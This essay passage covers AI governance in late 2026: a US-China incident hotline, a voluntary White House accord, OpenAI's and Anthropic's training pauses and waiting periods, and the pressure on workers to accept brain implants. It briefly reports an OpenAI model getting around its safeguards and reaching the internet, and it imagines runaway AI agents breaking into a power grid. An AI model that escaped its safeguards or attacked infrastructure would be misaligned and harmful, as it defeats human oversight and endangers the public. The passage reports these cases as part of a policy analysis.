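Despite his refusal, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in late September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, whose wording is nearly the same except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

A hotline could prevent an accidental war. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could use it to quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But neither government promised to build AI more slowly. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the hotline again at a summit on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the US Treasury secretary expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. In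 the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

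### Six weeks and fourteen days

The companies' pauses went further than anything the governments agreed to. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. The company said it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

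On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

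Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If each model helps to build the next, a wait of w days limits the number of generations in a year to

365 / w

which is about 26 for a 14-day wait, 6 for 60 days and 4 for 90 days. The 14-day rule therefore hardly slows a company that takes months to train a model. It would matter if AI cut that time to a few days, which is the runaway process that Good and Vinge described.

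In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and evaluators, but still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would need new safeguards before crossing each threshold. This would limit the capability gap, so people would not have to merge with machines to close it.

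| Step | What kind of step it is | Effect on the speed of AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Request to the US government | None so far |
| Embedded evaluators | Company promise, partly carried out | None directly, but could make limits easier to check |
| US-China channel and dialogue | Promise between governments | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | None |
| OpenAI's pauses | Action | Temporary delays at one company |
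| Anthropic's postponed training | Action | At least six weeks for one model |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Company rule, which it can change | Very small at present |
| 60 to 90 day wait, limits on superintelligence | Proposals for law or common standards | None unless adopted |
| State laws such as California's SB 53 | Binding duty to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No direct limit |

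Even the promises have been hard to keep in full. Evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies aren't giving evaluators quite the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports and audits will restrain a company that wants to game them.

Still, the pauses count against the simplest version of Vinge's claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work without waiting for a deal, which a player in the prisoner's dilemma would never do. Perhaps they fear the danger enough that the dilemma doesn't describe their incentives. Cynics can answer that the delays were short and good publicity. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A delay of a few weeks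 also hurts leading companies less than companies trying to catch up. The evidence would be much stronger if a company kept holding back while a rival overtook it, or if several companies accepted a limit that none could lift alone.

### Could people refuse to merge?

Competition could also force people to merge with machines. Suppose 100 equally good applicants want 10 jobs, so each has a 10 percent chance. If one gets a brain implant that improves her work, she is sure to be hired, so the others get implants too. Once all 100 have had brain surgery, each has a 10 percent chance again. Customers may get better work, but 90 applicants have taken the risk of surgery without getting a job.

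This is a good reason to give people a right to stay unenhanced. Brain surgery is dangerous and hard to reverse, and someone who accepts it to avoid losing her livelihood has hardly made a free choice. A right to refuse would also protect people who want implants, because they could have them removed without losing their jobs. And if a company's implants slightly distorted their users' judgement, people without them would be more likely to notice.

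Lawmakers can easily forbid employers to require implants. Wisconsin has prohibited compulsory microchip implants since 2006. Stopping employers from rewarding people who choose an implant is much harder. If implants let people do 20 percent more work and an employer pays by results, those who refuse earn about 17 percent less than their colleagues. If implants let people do ten times as much, those who refuse earn 90 percent less, and the right to refuse gives them little protection.

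A stronger law could ban the enhancement itself, as sports authorities ban drugs. That works in sport because spectators want a fair contest, but patients mostly want to survive. If an implant halved the number of deaths in surgery, patients could reasonably object to a surgeon who refused to get one. She could have the right to refuse brain surgery and still be barred from operating on other people.

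Armies already order soldiers to accept vaccinations, and a commander who thought brain implants were helping the enemy win battles would be reluctant to let soldiers refuse them. Two armies could agree not to use the implants. Inspectors could check such an agreement more easily than a ban on software, because implants show up on scans, but few armies would let a rival scan their troops.

The pressure to merge would be strong only while people with implants outperformed both unenhanced people and machines working alone. Today's best implant user is barely faster than someone with a mouse, so healthy workers face little pressure yet. If machines later do better without any human partner, employers will have no reason to hire people, with or without implants. Jobs that the law reserves for humans would be an exception. Judges, for example, would compete only with each other, and the pressure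 on them to accept implants could continue long after machines had become better at judging. A country that reserved jobs for people to prevent displacement might therefore also have to protect the people in those jobs from being forced to merge.
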